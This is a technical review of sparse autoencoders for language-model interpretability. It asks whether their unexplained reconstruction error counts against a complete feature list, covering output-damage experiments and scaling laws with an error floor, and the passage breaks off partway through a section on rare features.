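# Unexplained reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders as evidence against complete feature ontologies

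## What sparse dictionaries leave unexplained, and what could explain it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to decompose the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each state as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each item stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic text or the Golden Gate Bridge. The rebuilt state never quite matches the original. This difference, called the reconstruction error, poses a difficulty for the idea in interpretability research that a large enough dictionary would completely describe what the network represents.

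Lewis Smith (2024) notes in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that researchers have proposed listing all of a model's features and checking whether each one is safe. Important gaps in the list would make that check much less useful, though how much less depends on what is missing.

### Features as directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it holds a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, called the token's activation. A single number in this list, or neuron, often tracks several unrelated properties of the text. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) call this difficulty polysemanticity in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

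The usual solution is to look for meaning in directions instead of single numbers. A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that the network represents as a unit. In the simplest account, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the more strongly the property is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. When features occur together, their vectors add. If y₁ is the direction for French and y₂ the direction for legal language, a French contract produces w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ plus whatever else the activation contains, where w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the two features.

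A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. This arrangement, called superposition, works when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time. The overlap causes interference, in which reading off one feature also picks up traces of the others.

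*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the smallest possible case, two features in a single dimension. One feature adds 1 to the activation and the other subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are present, because they cancel and the activation is zero, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this decoder explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 1%. A linear decoder, which can only rescale the activation and add a constant, never explains more than half, however rare the features are. A feature can therefore be almost fully recoverable from an activation even when a linear decoder recovers only part of it.

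### The sparse autoencoder and its two scores

If activations really are sparse sums of overlapping directions, an algorithm might recover those directions from the activations alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this with an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted a large number of interpretable features. The general design, in the form that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, give for it, has two steps:

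h = σ(E(x − b) + a)

x̂ = Dh + b

The encoder (the first line) takes an activation x and computes a much longer vector h, nearly all of whose entries are zero. Each entry is a latent, one item of the dictionary, and its value is the strength with which that item is present. The decoder multiplies each strength by the latent's direction, a column of the matrix D, and adds the results up to get the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets a and b to make this quantity small:

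‖x − x̂‖² + S(h)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The term S(h) penalises using many latents, and designs differ mainly in how they enforce this sparsity. Older SAEs penalise the sum of the latents' strengths. TopK SAEs need no penalty, because the function σ keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs zero every entry below a learned threshold and penalise the number of nonzero entries left.

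Two scores describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the mean squared error divided by the total variance of the activations. An invented example with two-dimensional activations shows both. Suppose an SAE has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and offsets of zero in the decoder. Four tokens pass through it:

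| Token | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | latent 1 at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | latent 2 at strength 2 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| C | (1, 1) | latents 1 and 2 at strength 1 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| D | (−3, −4) | latent 3 at strength 5 | (−3, −4) | 0 |

Five latent activations over four tokens give an L0 of 1.25. The activation vectors average to zero, so their total variance is the mean of their squared lengths: (5 + 4 + 2 + 25)/4 = 9. The mean squared error is 1/4, so the FVU is 0.25/9, or 2.8%.

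If latent 2 also fired on token A, at strength 1, the error would vanish and L0 would rise to 1.5. If latent 3 were deleted instead, token D would be entirely unexplained, L0 would fall to 1, and the FVU would rise to 72%.

Real SAEs are much bigger. Engels and colleagues closely study one for Google's Gemma 2 9B model that has about 16,000 latents and an L0 near 60, on activations of fewer than 5,000 dimensions. According to figures that Shi and colleagues collect, Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

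### What a complete list would have to be

An ontology is an inventory of the kinds of things that exist. A complete feature ontology for a layer of a network would be a fixed list of directions y₁ to yₙ such that every activation the network produces has the form

x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + r

where the strengths vary from token to token, only a few of them are above zero at once, and the remainder r is unimportant. "Unimportant" can mean two things here. The remainder might hold little of the variance, or the network's output might stay the same without it. Neither guarantees the other.

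Without the condition that few strengths be above zero, every network would have a complete ontology. Any full set of perpendicular axes would provide one if each axis had two latents, one pointing each way. For a 4,000-dimensional activation, that makes 8,000 latents, which rebuild every activation exactly with up to 4,000 of them active at a time. In the invented example, latents along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) bring the error to zero at an L0 of 1.75. The same construction also works on a network with random weights, so its success is not evidence about what a network represents. The Gemma SAE's 16,000 latents are more than enough for this construction, but the SAE leaves an error because its training held L0 near 60.

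An SAE of unlimited width can also reach zero error. With one latent for every activation in the data, it does so at an L0 of 1, and its "ontology" is then a copy of the dataset. Smith credits this observation to Leo Gao, who studied SAEs at OpenAI. An FVU of, say, 20% therefore means little by itself, because it depends on how many latents the SAE has and how many it uses per token. An SAE that lowers its FVU by using twice as many latents per token has not necessarily come closer to the network's own features.

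Smith's essay is the clearest statement of how much the completeness claim assumes. Researchers often say that networks represent features as directions, and Smith separates two readings of that sentence. On the weak hypothesis, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. On the strong hypothesis, all or the vast majority are. Smith regards the weak one as well supported, explaining later that this meant only that researchers can often find fairly uncontroversial examples. The strong one is another matter, since no number of examples shows that the network contains nothing else. Add the assumption that each direction has one meaning a person can understand, and the strong hypothesis implies that a large enough catalogue is a complete description of the model. (Completeness in the sense of the formula above does not need that extra assumption. A network could consist wholly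 of directions that nobody can interpret.)

Smith argues against the strong hypothesis using a regress argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose a chess program selects a legal move using an internal representation of the board. Some process must still derive the move from that representation, and if that process needs a further representation, the regress never ends. At some point the program must act in accordance with the rule for moving knights without any internal item that stands for the rule. Dennett calls this tacit representation. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that the regress is probably fatal to versions of the hypothesis that require human-readable meanings, and that a better title would have called the hypothesis plainly wrong.

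The argument shows that a list of features cannot fully explain how a network computes, because some of the knowledge must be in the processing. But it does not show that activations contain anything besides features, because the knight rule could be stored entirely in the weights between layers while every activation on either side was a sparse sum of features. Even an SAE that reconstructed those activations perfectly would then miss the rule. Any error in reconstructing activations needs a separate explanation.

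Some readers of the essay doubted that any experiment could distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features happen to be uninterpretable. Smith answered that finding a structure with a clear role in the network's algorithm, but no good description in terms of directions, would be strong evidence against the strong hypothesis. Smith also argued that if a true set of features exists, a wide enough and well-tuned SAE should converge on it, perhaps with a visible break in the scaling curves, but knew of no evidence that this happens even in toy models. This counts only weakly against the strong hypothesis, since the training method could be what prevents convergence.

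Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), separates the claim that each feature is one-dimensional from the claim that features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. Olah thinks the second matters much more, because most interpretability work can adapt if some features need two or three dimensions, but if features do not add, it is "back to the drawing board". A defender of complete ontologies could therefore give up one-dimensional features and still claim a complete list of features, some of them planes or curved surfaces. A standard SAE would still leave an error on those features.

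### Four explanations of the remainder

Several things could contribute to the variance an SAE leaves unexplained, and they imply different results when someone widens the SAE, tries to predict the error from the activation with a linear map, or removes the error and checks how the model's output changes.

| Explanation | Wider SAE, same L0 | Linear prediction of the error from the activation | Effect on the output |
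|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered features | Error keeps falling | Good while many features are missing, worse as fewer remain | Yes, on tokens where the missing features occur |
| Structure not made of discrete features | Error falls slowly, with no natural end point | Partial | Yes, if later layers use the structure |
| Computation or noise not organised as features | Error levels off | Often good | Large for computation, small for noise |
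| Introduced error | Error need not fall | Poor, apart from uniform shrinkage | Yes, but as damage from the substitution |

**Undiscovered features** are the explanation most favorable to a complete ontology. On this view, a complete list of features exists, but the SAE has so far learned only the common ones. Deleting latent 3 in the invented example produced this kind of error. A wider dictionary can learn rarer features, so the error should keep shrinking until no features are missing. A linear map should also predict much of the error. If the missing directions are perpendicular to the learned ones, projecting the activation onto the missing directions, which is a linear operation, isolates the missing part exactly. With superposition, the directions overlap and the projection picks up interference, as in the one-dimensional case where linear decoding recovered only half the variance.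 The error could therefore consist entirely of features even if a linear map predicts it imperfectly.

A falling error curve is weaker evidence for this explanation than it looks, because error can fall without the SAE discovering any new features. Smith imagines a network that represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes. A wide SAE can learn nine latents for the combinations (red circle, blue square and so on) instead of the six true features. It then needs one active latent per object instead of two, and can use the freed part of its sparsity budget to reduce error elsewhere.

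**Structure not made of discrete features** covers cases where the network represents something systematically, but as a continuum. *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025) reports, for example, that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. An SAE can only approximate a curve with a set of separate directions. More latents make the approximation finer, but there is no width at which the SAE has found "all the features" of the curve. Shi and colleagues add that curvature alone does not prove the error must level off above zero. Linear prediction of the error should partly succeed. It can pick up a dimension of the curve that the SAE neglects, but the gap between the curve and its approximation oscillates along the curve, and a linear map cannot follow that. If later layers use the position on the curve, the error should affect the output.

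Engels and colleagues use "dense component" for **computation or noise not organised as features**, a part of the activation that is not a sum of few directions. It could be random variation left over from training, a by-product of Smith's tacit computation, or a nonlinear representation that does not fit in any small set of dimensions. In the later thesis, Engels suggests that SAEs may systematically miss certain subspaces because the features there are inherently dense, meaning active on most tokens. Greater width should not help much at fixed L0, since describing something spread over hundreds of dimensions takes hundreds of active latents. Linear prediction may still work well, because the dense part is in the activation and a linear map can copy it out wherever the learned features vary little. Removing the dense part should change the output little if it is noise, but should change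 the results of later layers if they depend on it.

**Introduced error** arises when the dictionary contains the right feature, but the SAE gets its direction slightly wrong or assigns it the wrong strength. Penalising the sum of strengths makes them too low, an effect called shrinkage. If a single feature has true strength w, and the SAE's strength v minimises (w − v)² + λv, where λ sets the size of the penalty, then v = w − λ/2. A wider dictionary doesn't change this result. TopK and JumpReLU designs largely avoid shrinkage, but Engels and colleagues still found that JumpReLU reconstructions for Gemma 2 were about 10% shorter than the activations. This doesn't establish shrinkage, because a reconstruction that gets every strength right but omits a perpendicular part holding 19% of the activation's squared length is also 10% too short.

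A tight limit on active latents per token has a similar effect. A TopK SAE with k = 50 must drop 20 features from an activation that contains 70, even if its dictionary has all of them. Raising k would help, but adding latents to the dictionary would not. In the invented example, a threshold removed token A's second feature in the same way. Encoders also make mistakes because they compute all the strengths in one quick pass, when a slower search over the same dictionary could find better ones. Since the SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation, Engels and colleagues assume that a linear map cannot predict introduced error at all. This is a simplification, because uniform shrinkage is linear (if every reconstruction is 0.9x, the error is 0.1x). Introduced error can harm the output when someone substitutes the reconstruction for the activation, but this harm comes from a flaw in the SAE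 and implies nothing about the network's features.

These explanations can all hold at once, and Engels and colleagues model the error as a sum of undiscovered features, a dense component and introduced error. No single test distinguishes them all. Undiscovered features and a dense component can both be linearly predictable, so telling them apart requires checking which shrinks in a wider SAE. An error floor that persists as width grows could come from a dense component or from introduced error, and linear prediction is the more useful test in that case. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, reaches a similar position. It identifies representation geometry, sparsity budget, training data coverage and encoder accuracy as separate bottlenecks, and recommends varying the suspected one while holding the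 others fixed.

### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers often call the unexplained part "dark matter", but the phrase has two different meanings. Engels and colleagues use it for unexplained variance, the quantity that FVU measures, whatever its cause. Olah uses it for features so rare that no practical dictionary would find them. He argues that such features exist because models know many more specific things than SAEs have found latents for.

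FVU does not measure the share of features that remain undiscovered. A feature that occurs on one token in a billion adds about a billionth of its squared strength to the total variance, so a layer could have an FVU close to zero while most of its features were still unknown. It could also have an FVU of 20% with every feature found, if the unexplained variance were noise. Shi and colleagues found the name applied to other quantities too, including the share of influence in a traced circuit that runs through unexplained terms, and they warn that figures for one quantity cannot be substituted for figures for another.

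## How much the missing part matters to the model's output

If the reconstruction error did not affect later layers, a defender of complete ontologies could call it noise and leave it off the list of features, however much variance it contained. The obvious test is to replace the original activation with an SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the model's predictions change.

### Loss and KL divergence

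For each position in a text, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Researchers often turn the rise in loss into a score:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_patched) / (L_ablated − L_original)

L_patched is the loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_ablated is the loss after removing all of the activation's content. *SharedSAE* (2026) removes it by inserting the mean activation, while some older work inserts zeros. A score of 1 means inserting the reconstruction did not change the loss.

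High scores on this measure are easy to get because ablating a layer does so much damage. Suppose the original loss is 3.3, and it rises to 3.6 with the SAE's reconstruction and 10.3 with ablation. The SAE then recovers 96% of the loss, although an increase of 0.3 is substantial for a language model. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, say that good SAEs score 80–99% when measured against zero ablation, and that a model at 80% performs like a much smaller one.

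Loss also depends only on the probability of the one token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log (P(t)/Q(t))

Here P(t) is the original model's probability for token t, Q(t) is the probability after the substitution, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For example, with a vocabulary of three tokens, the original model might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the patched model 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, both models have the same loss, but the KL divergence is 0.42.

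An unfaithful reconstruction can even lower the model's loss. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that give a loss about 0.2 lower than the model's own activations do. These reconstructions still change what the model does, but a score based on loss would rate them above a perfect reconstruction.

### Gurnee's experiment

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee used KL divergence to test whether SAE errors do more harm than other errors of the same size. He used GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional activations, and SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on its residual stream. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its output, so replacing it at one layer replaces everything the model has computed up to that point.

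Gurnee measured the distance ε between each activation x and its reconstruction x̂, then picked a point at the same distance from x in a uniformly random direction. He ran the model once with x̂ in place of x and once with the random point, and compared the two KL divergences from the original predictions. He repeated this one layer at a time over 2 million tokens, in 16,000 sequences of 128.

If SAE errors were like random noise, the two divergences would match. In the residual stream, the divergence from the reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times the divergence from random noise, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee expected a smaller gap there because the substitution changes only one component's contribution to the stream.

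Shrinkage does not explain the gap between the reconstruction and a random point, because rescaling x to the length of x̂ while keeping its direction produced almost no divergence. The gap also did not depend on errors accumulating across tokens. When Gurnee replaced only the activation at token 32, the reconstruction still caused more than twice as much divergence as a random point at that token and, except at the last layer, at the next one. Gurnee's sequences were no longer than the 128 tokens the SAEs were trained on, so the gap did not come from the severe deterioration that Anders and Bloom found in the same SAEs on longer contexts.

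The results varied widely between tokens. For each token he tested, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random points at the same distance. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point, but many others did far more. He found no obvious pattern in the worst tokens and no correlation between a token's frequency and its gap. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, which suggests that some contexts are hard for SAEs throughout the model.

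Gurnee called the errors pathological and offered several possible causes:

- The SAEs might drop features that are active on most tokens. GPT-2 small's position signal alone spans about 20 dimensions, so an SAE would need about 20 active latents to record where a token stands in the text.
- Some features might form continuous families or be nonlinear in a way that a sum of directions cannot capture.
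- The SAEs might need more training, or a different number of active latents at each layer.
- GPT-2 might be unusual.
- Random noise might be a poor comparison, because activations do not vary equally in all directions.

The last possibility turned out to matter most.

### A fairer comparison

Suppose a model's output depends equally on m of the d dimensions of an activation and not at all on the others. A random error vector of length ε has, on average, only m/d of its squared length in the dimensions that matter. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an error of the same length that lies wholly in those dimensions increases KL divergence about d/m times as much. Gurnee's illustration had 1,000 dimensions, of which the model mostly ignores 500, which gives a ratio of two. His observed ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 would require the output to depend on between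 170 and 350 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. Real sensitivity is graded rather than all-or-nothing, but by this calculation the gap could arise without anything specific to SAEs.

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found direct evidence that random noise is a weak baseline. Although they did not test SAE errors, they perturbed GPT-2 small's activations in various directions and found it far less sensitive to uniformly random ones than to random ones with the same mean and covariance as real activations. (The covariance describes how much activations vary along each direction, and which coordinates vary together.)

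They also found what they call activation plateaus. They could rotate a real activation by around 40 degrees in a random direction before the output changed much, but when they started from an artificial activation, the output changed at once. They tentatively explain this as error correction. A network that stores features in superposition has to tolerate interference, so later layers may filter out small traces of many features. Uniform noise produces traces of this kind, but an error concentrated on a few features does not, so it would still affect the output.

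An early reply to Gurnee had used similar reasoning to argue that his result mildly supported SAEs. If a dictionary has the right directions but slightly wrong strengths, its errors point along real features and should do more damage than random noise. Gurnee thought this argument was sensible but incomplete, because it predicts that reconstructions will almost always be worse than random points, and many were not.

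Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran Gurnee's test with a better baseline. Heimersheim and Mendel had moved each activation toward another one, along x′ − x. Lee and Heimersheim noticed that this direction includes −x, so part of the effect comes from erasing the original activation. They instead took two unrelated activations x₁ and x₂ and moved x along x₁ − x₂. If activations are sums of features, this is a natural choice:

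x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ (wᵢ(x₁) − wᵢ(x₂)) yᵢ

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the constant offset and leaves a combination of feature directions. The researchers also tried differences between two artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real ones.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed that reconstructions disrupt the model's output much more than uniform noise does. Most of that gap disappeared when they used either of the new baselines instead. At layer 6, SAEs of different sparsity produced nearly the same divergence as the artificial differences. At other layers the two matched less closely, and in Lee's forum write-up (2024) the SAE's divergence is sometimes above the artificial baseline and sometimes below it. They could not explain this variation.

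Gurnee's measurement therefore holds up, but "pathological" was too strong, because SAE errors are about as harmful as other errors that match the covariance of the activations. The result still counts against the view that the remainder is mostly noise in directions that later layers ignore. If it were, reconstructions should have done much less damage than the covariance-matched baseline.

However, it doesn't show that the errors consist of features. The artificial baseline matches only the covariance of real activations and contains no particular features, yet at layer 6 it did nearly the same damage as differences between real activations.

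### Damage that needs no new features

If missing features caused all of the damage, repairing it would require more latents, or at least more active ones. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that some of it has a simpler cause. Standard training minimises squared error, which treats all directions alike however much the output depends on them. Karvonen trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M in this way, then used a different objective for the last 25 million of 500 million tokens:

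½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL)

The KL term compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Karvonen reset α at every batch to give the KL term and the squared error equal weight, since the raw squared error could be 50 to 1,000 times as large. This short fine-tune removed 20–50% of the extra loss that the SAE caused. It did as well as end-to-end training, which uses the KL term from the start and takes much more compute, except at the sparsest setting (20 active latents per token), where it did worse.

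Restricting the fine-tune to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weights, which leaves far fewer numbers to adjust, still gave more than half of the benefit. Leaving the SAE unchanged and passing its output through a small additional module gave about 60%. Combining these modules with the fine-tune added little, so the methods were probably fixing the same fault.

The additional module is the most informative case because it receives only the reconstruction, so it cannot restore anything the reconstruction has lost. It can only put what is left into a form that later layers handle better. By Karvonen's figures, then, roughly 12–30% of the extra loss could be removed without restoring any missing information. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the SAE fixed and trained small adjustments to the model around it. Karvonen found this slightly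 less effective than fine-tuning the SAE.

At least half of the extra loss remained after the fine-tune. Some of it could reflect missing features, but the experiment does not measure how much, since better training or a looser sparsity limit might reduce the loss further. The fine-tune also had mixed effects on tests of whether latents match known concepts. SAEs trained end to end did worse on several of those tests than ordinary SAEs with similar loss, so matching the model's output does not guarantee that an SAE has found the model's features.

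End-to-end SAEs also show that output damage depends only loosely on the size of the error. In Lee and Heimersheim's tests, these SAEs left large errors that had little effect on predictions. When the researchers extended those errors in the same direction, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are 82 apart on average. Lee suspects that these SAEs lower their KL by using parts of activation space that real activations rarely occupy. If so, a small effect on the output may reflect where the error lies in that space more than how little the SAE has missed.

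### Explaining less variance and predicting better

Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, produced a clear case in which variance and behaviour move in opposite directions. Much of a residual stream activation is information carried over from earlier layers, and SAEs trained separately at each layer have to relearn it every time. A ReSAE avoids this by first predicting the later layer's activation from an earlier one with a linear map and a constant, then training an SAE on whatever the prediction misses. To reconstruct the later layer, it adds the two parts:

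x̂_later = A x̂_earlier + c + (SAE reconstruction of the new part)

The researchers compared ReSAEs with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Depending on the number of active latents, the ordinary SAEs explained 82–90% of the variance and the ReSAEs explained 78–86%. Yet the ReSAEs preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level when each SAE received activations from an undisturbed run of the model. With 320 active latents per layer, the ReSAEs gave a loss of 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

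In a harder test, errors build up because each SAE receives activations that earlier replacements have already altered. On Pythia, the ordinary SAEs did better with few active latents, and the ReSAEs did better with 160 and 320. On Gemma 2 9B, tested only with 160, the ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.74–1.09, roughly half the increase of 1.59–2.37 with ordinary SAEs.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that ReSAEs use less of their capacity on what the model only carries forward and more on what the next layers compute with. Some of the advantage may instead come from having more active latents. Because A x̂_earlier is part of the later reconstruction, the latents active at earlier layers contribute to it too. At the fourth Pythia layer, a ReSAE with k = 320 can use 1,280 active latents, whereas an ordinary SAE has 320. This difference matters a great deal in the undisturbed test, where the fourth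 replacement overwrites the whole stream and the earlier ones no longer affect the output. The extra latents could help explain the better predictions, but they make the lower explained variance more surprising.

Two other papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a single direction holds 97% of the variance in the GPT-2 activations they studied, so explained variance mostly measures how well an SAE rebuilds that direction. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) examines whether the effects of individual features predict their combined effect. Across six matched SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the rank correlations between the fraction of variance unexplained and two kinds of prediction error were all between −0.11 and 0.03.

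KL divergence can also miss the loss of something that one task depends on, because it is usually averaged over ordinary text. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2 small with nearly equal error and sparsity. One SAE in each pair was also trained to keep as much as possible of what a linear probe could read from the activations. On web text, these SAEs had 1–3% lower KL than their partners. But on prompts where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, they were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate.

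### Whether the remainder carries information

Inserting a reconstruction removes whatever the error contained and puts the model into a state it might never reach by itself. Either change could disturb the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gives some reason to worry about the second. Activations assembled from SAE latents lacked the plateaus that surround real ones, regions where small changes have little effect on the output, so later layers may be less tolerant of small flaws in them. *Activation Plateaus*, a 2025 follow-up to the plateau work, traces this tolerance to the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time.

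Researchers can separate the two effects by moving the error from one prompt to another instead of deleting it. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* describes such a test on Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "the girl" and "the girls". Copying error terms from one sentence into the other made the model favour the verb form that suited the sentence they came from. It is hard to see why an unfamiliar state would favour that particular verb form rather than make predictions worse in general. At least on this task, the error seems to carry information that the model uses. More than one part of the error probably affects the output, since Engels and colleagues found that the part a linear map cannot predict also raises the loss, roughly in proportion to its size.

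The remainder can contain useful information without containing any undiscovered features. The error from uniform shrinkage is a scaled-down copy of x, so it holds all the information in x, including whether the subject is singular or plural, even if the dictionary is complete. The output tests make it unlikely that the remainder is only harmless noise, but they cannot show whether a larger dictionary would capture it.

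## The error floor in scaling laws and the argument from rare features

If the reconstruction error consists of undiscovered features, it should keep shrinking as dictionaries grow. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each trained dictionaries with more than ten million latents, large enough to start testing this. OpenAI fitted a curve in which part of the error remains however wide the SAE becomes. Chris Olah of Anthropic argued that most features are too rare to appear in any existing dictionary.

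### A power law with a floor

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs of many widths on activations from GPT-2 small and models in the GPT-4 family. To find the lowest error their method could reach at each width, they trained each SAE until its error, measured as FVU, had almost stopped falling.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, write the resulting law as

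L(n,k) = A(k)·n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

where n is the number of latents and k is the number active on each token. The first term is the reducible error, which falls as the dictionary widens. A(k) sets its size, and α(k) sets how fast it falls. B(k) is the floor, the error that would remain at unlimited width. For GPT-4, the coefficients that Gao and colleagues report give

A(k) = 0.61·k^0.26

α(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

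B(k) = 0.27·k^(−0.085)

With 32 active latents, the law gives these values:

| Latents | Reducible error | Floor | Total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The exponent α(32) is 0.16, so doubling the number of latents removes about 11% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 70 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the error floor makes up two-thirds of the predicted error.

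Allowing more active latents makes extra width more useful, because α(k) rises with k. But raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the floor, B(k), only from 0.20 to 0.18. The law can't hold for large k, since reconstruction becomes trivial once k approaches the number of dimensions. On GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends had clearly departed from the law by k = 512.

Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens. Inserting its reconstructions raised GPT-4's loss to that of a language model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. The SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, so this is another case where that score is high despite a large drop in performance.

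### Why they added the floor

Gao and colleagues initially expected no floor, since an SAE of unlimited width can reach zero error. They added the constant because the curve fitted substantially worse without it.

Their tentative explanation is that activations contain a spectrum of components, some more structured than others. As a dictionary widens, it captures the structured components quickly and the less structured ones slowly. The least structured components are pure noise, which has no recurring directions for a latent to learn.

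To see how slowly an SAE learns noise, they trained SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions, using 32 active latents. The error fell with an exponent of about −0.04. On real GPT-2 small activations, which also have 768 dimensions, the exponent was about −0.26. The difference is large in practice:

| | GPT-2 small activations | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | −0.26 | −0.04 |
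| Reducible error removed by doubling the width | 16% | 3% |
| Error removed by 1,000 times the width | 83% | 24% |
| Increase in width needed to halve the error | 14 times | 34 million times |

The control shows that a sparse dictionary can exploit much more structure in real activations than in noise. It also shows how a mixture of structure and noise could produce the bend in the curve. If a fifth of the variance were noise, wider SAEs would steadily reduce the error on the rest, and the total error would appear to level off near 20%.

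However, the error on the noise in this experiment keeps falling very slowly and has no floor. B(k) may therefore stand for a second power law with a tiny exponent, which looks nearly constant over the widths that are feasible to train. This would also reconcile a fitted floor with the fact that an unlimited dictionary has none.

The model may still use whatever makes up the error floor. Dense information that later layers depend on would be as hard for an SAE to reconstruct as noise, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because it tests only reconstruction.

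### How well the data support a floor

The fitted floor, B(k), is an extrapolation. Nobody has trained an SAE wide enough for the reducible error to disappear, so the value of B(k) depends on assuming that the rest of the curve is an exact power law. If the true exponent shrinks gradually with width, the fit will still assign some of the error to a constant.

The largest dictionary, the 16-million-latent SAE, would have been the best check on the law, but Gao and colleagues lacked the compute to train it to convergence, so they left it out of the fitted series. The bottom row of the first table is therefore predicted from the law.

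Wider SAEs need more training data. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so the number of tokens per latent falls as the dictionary widens. Gao and colleagues note that this trend must break eventually, because each latent would otherwise get almost no training signal. Stopping training too early would hurt latents for rare features most, and would make the curve flatten for reasons unrelated to the network.

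Some of the floor could also be introduced error. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the latents that the encoder had selected for each token but recalculated their strengths to minimise the error. This noticeably improved the reconstructions of both TopK SAEs and older ReLU SAEs. The strengths could still be inaccurate in wider dictionaries, but they do not report how much of the fitted floor would vanish with better strengths.

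The active-latent limit is a less convincing explanation. If the floor came from features that the dictionary had learned but could not activate within that limit, quadrupling k should lower the floor a lot, but in the fitted law it falls by only 11%.

Anthropic's scaling studies neither confirm nor contradict the floor. In April 2024, Anthropic researchers studied SAEs on a four-layer transformer and tracked the squared error plus five times the summed latent strengths. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the same approach to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. It reports that this combined loss fell approximately as a power law of training compute, and it does not mention a floor.

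But the combined loss includes the sparsity penalty, so it can fall when the penalty falls and the reconstruction error stays the same. The reconstruction error is also very sensitive to the number of active latents, which can vary between runs. In the four-layer model, SAEs with 131,072 latents had an FVU of 0.25 with about 9 latents active and 0.10 with about 82. Gao and colleagues held the number of active latents, k, fixed, so their curves are better evidence of how width affects the error.

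### The argument from rare features

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. To check how complete the dictionaries were, they looked for features representing individual members of familiar categories. For each member, they gave the model a phrase naming it, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe what each feature responded to. A human rater then judged whether any description specifically identified that member.

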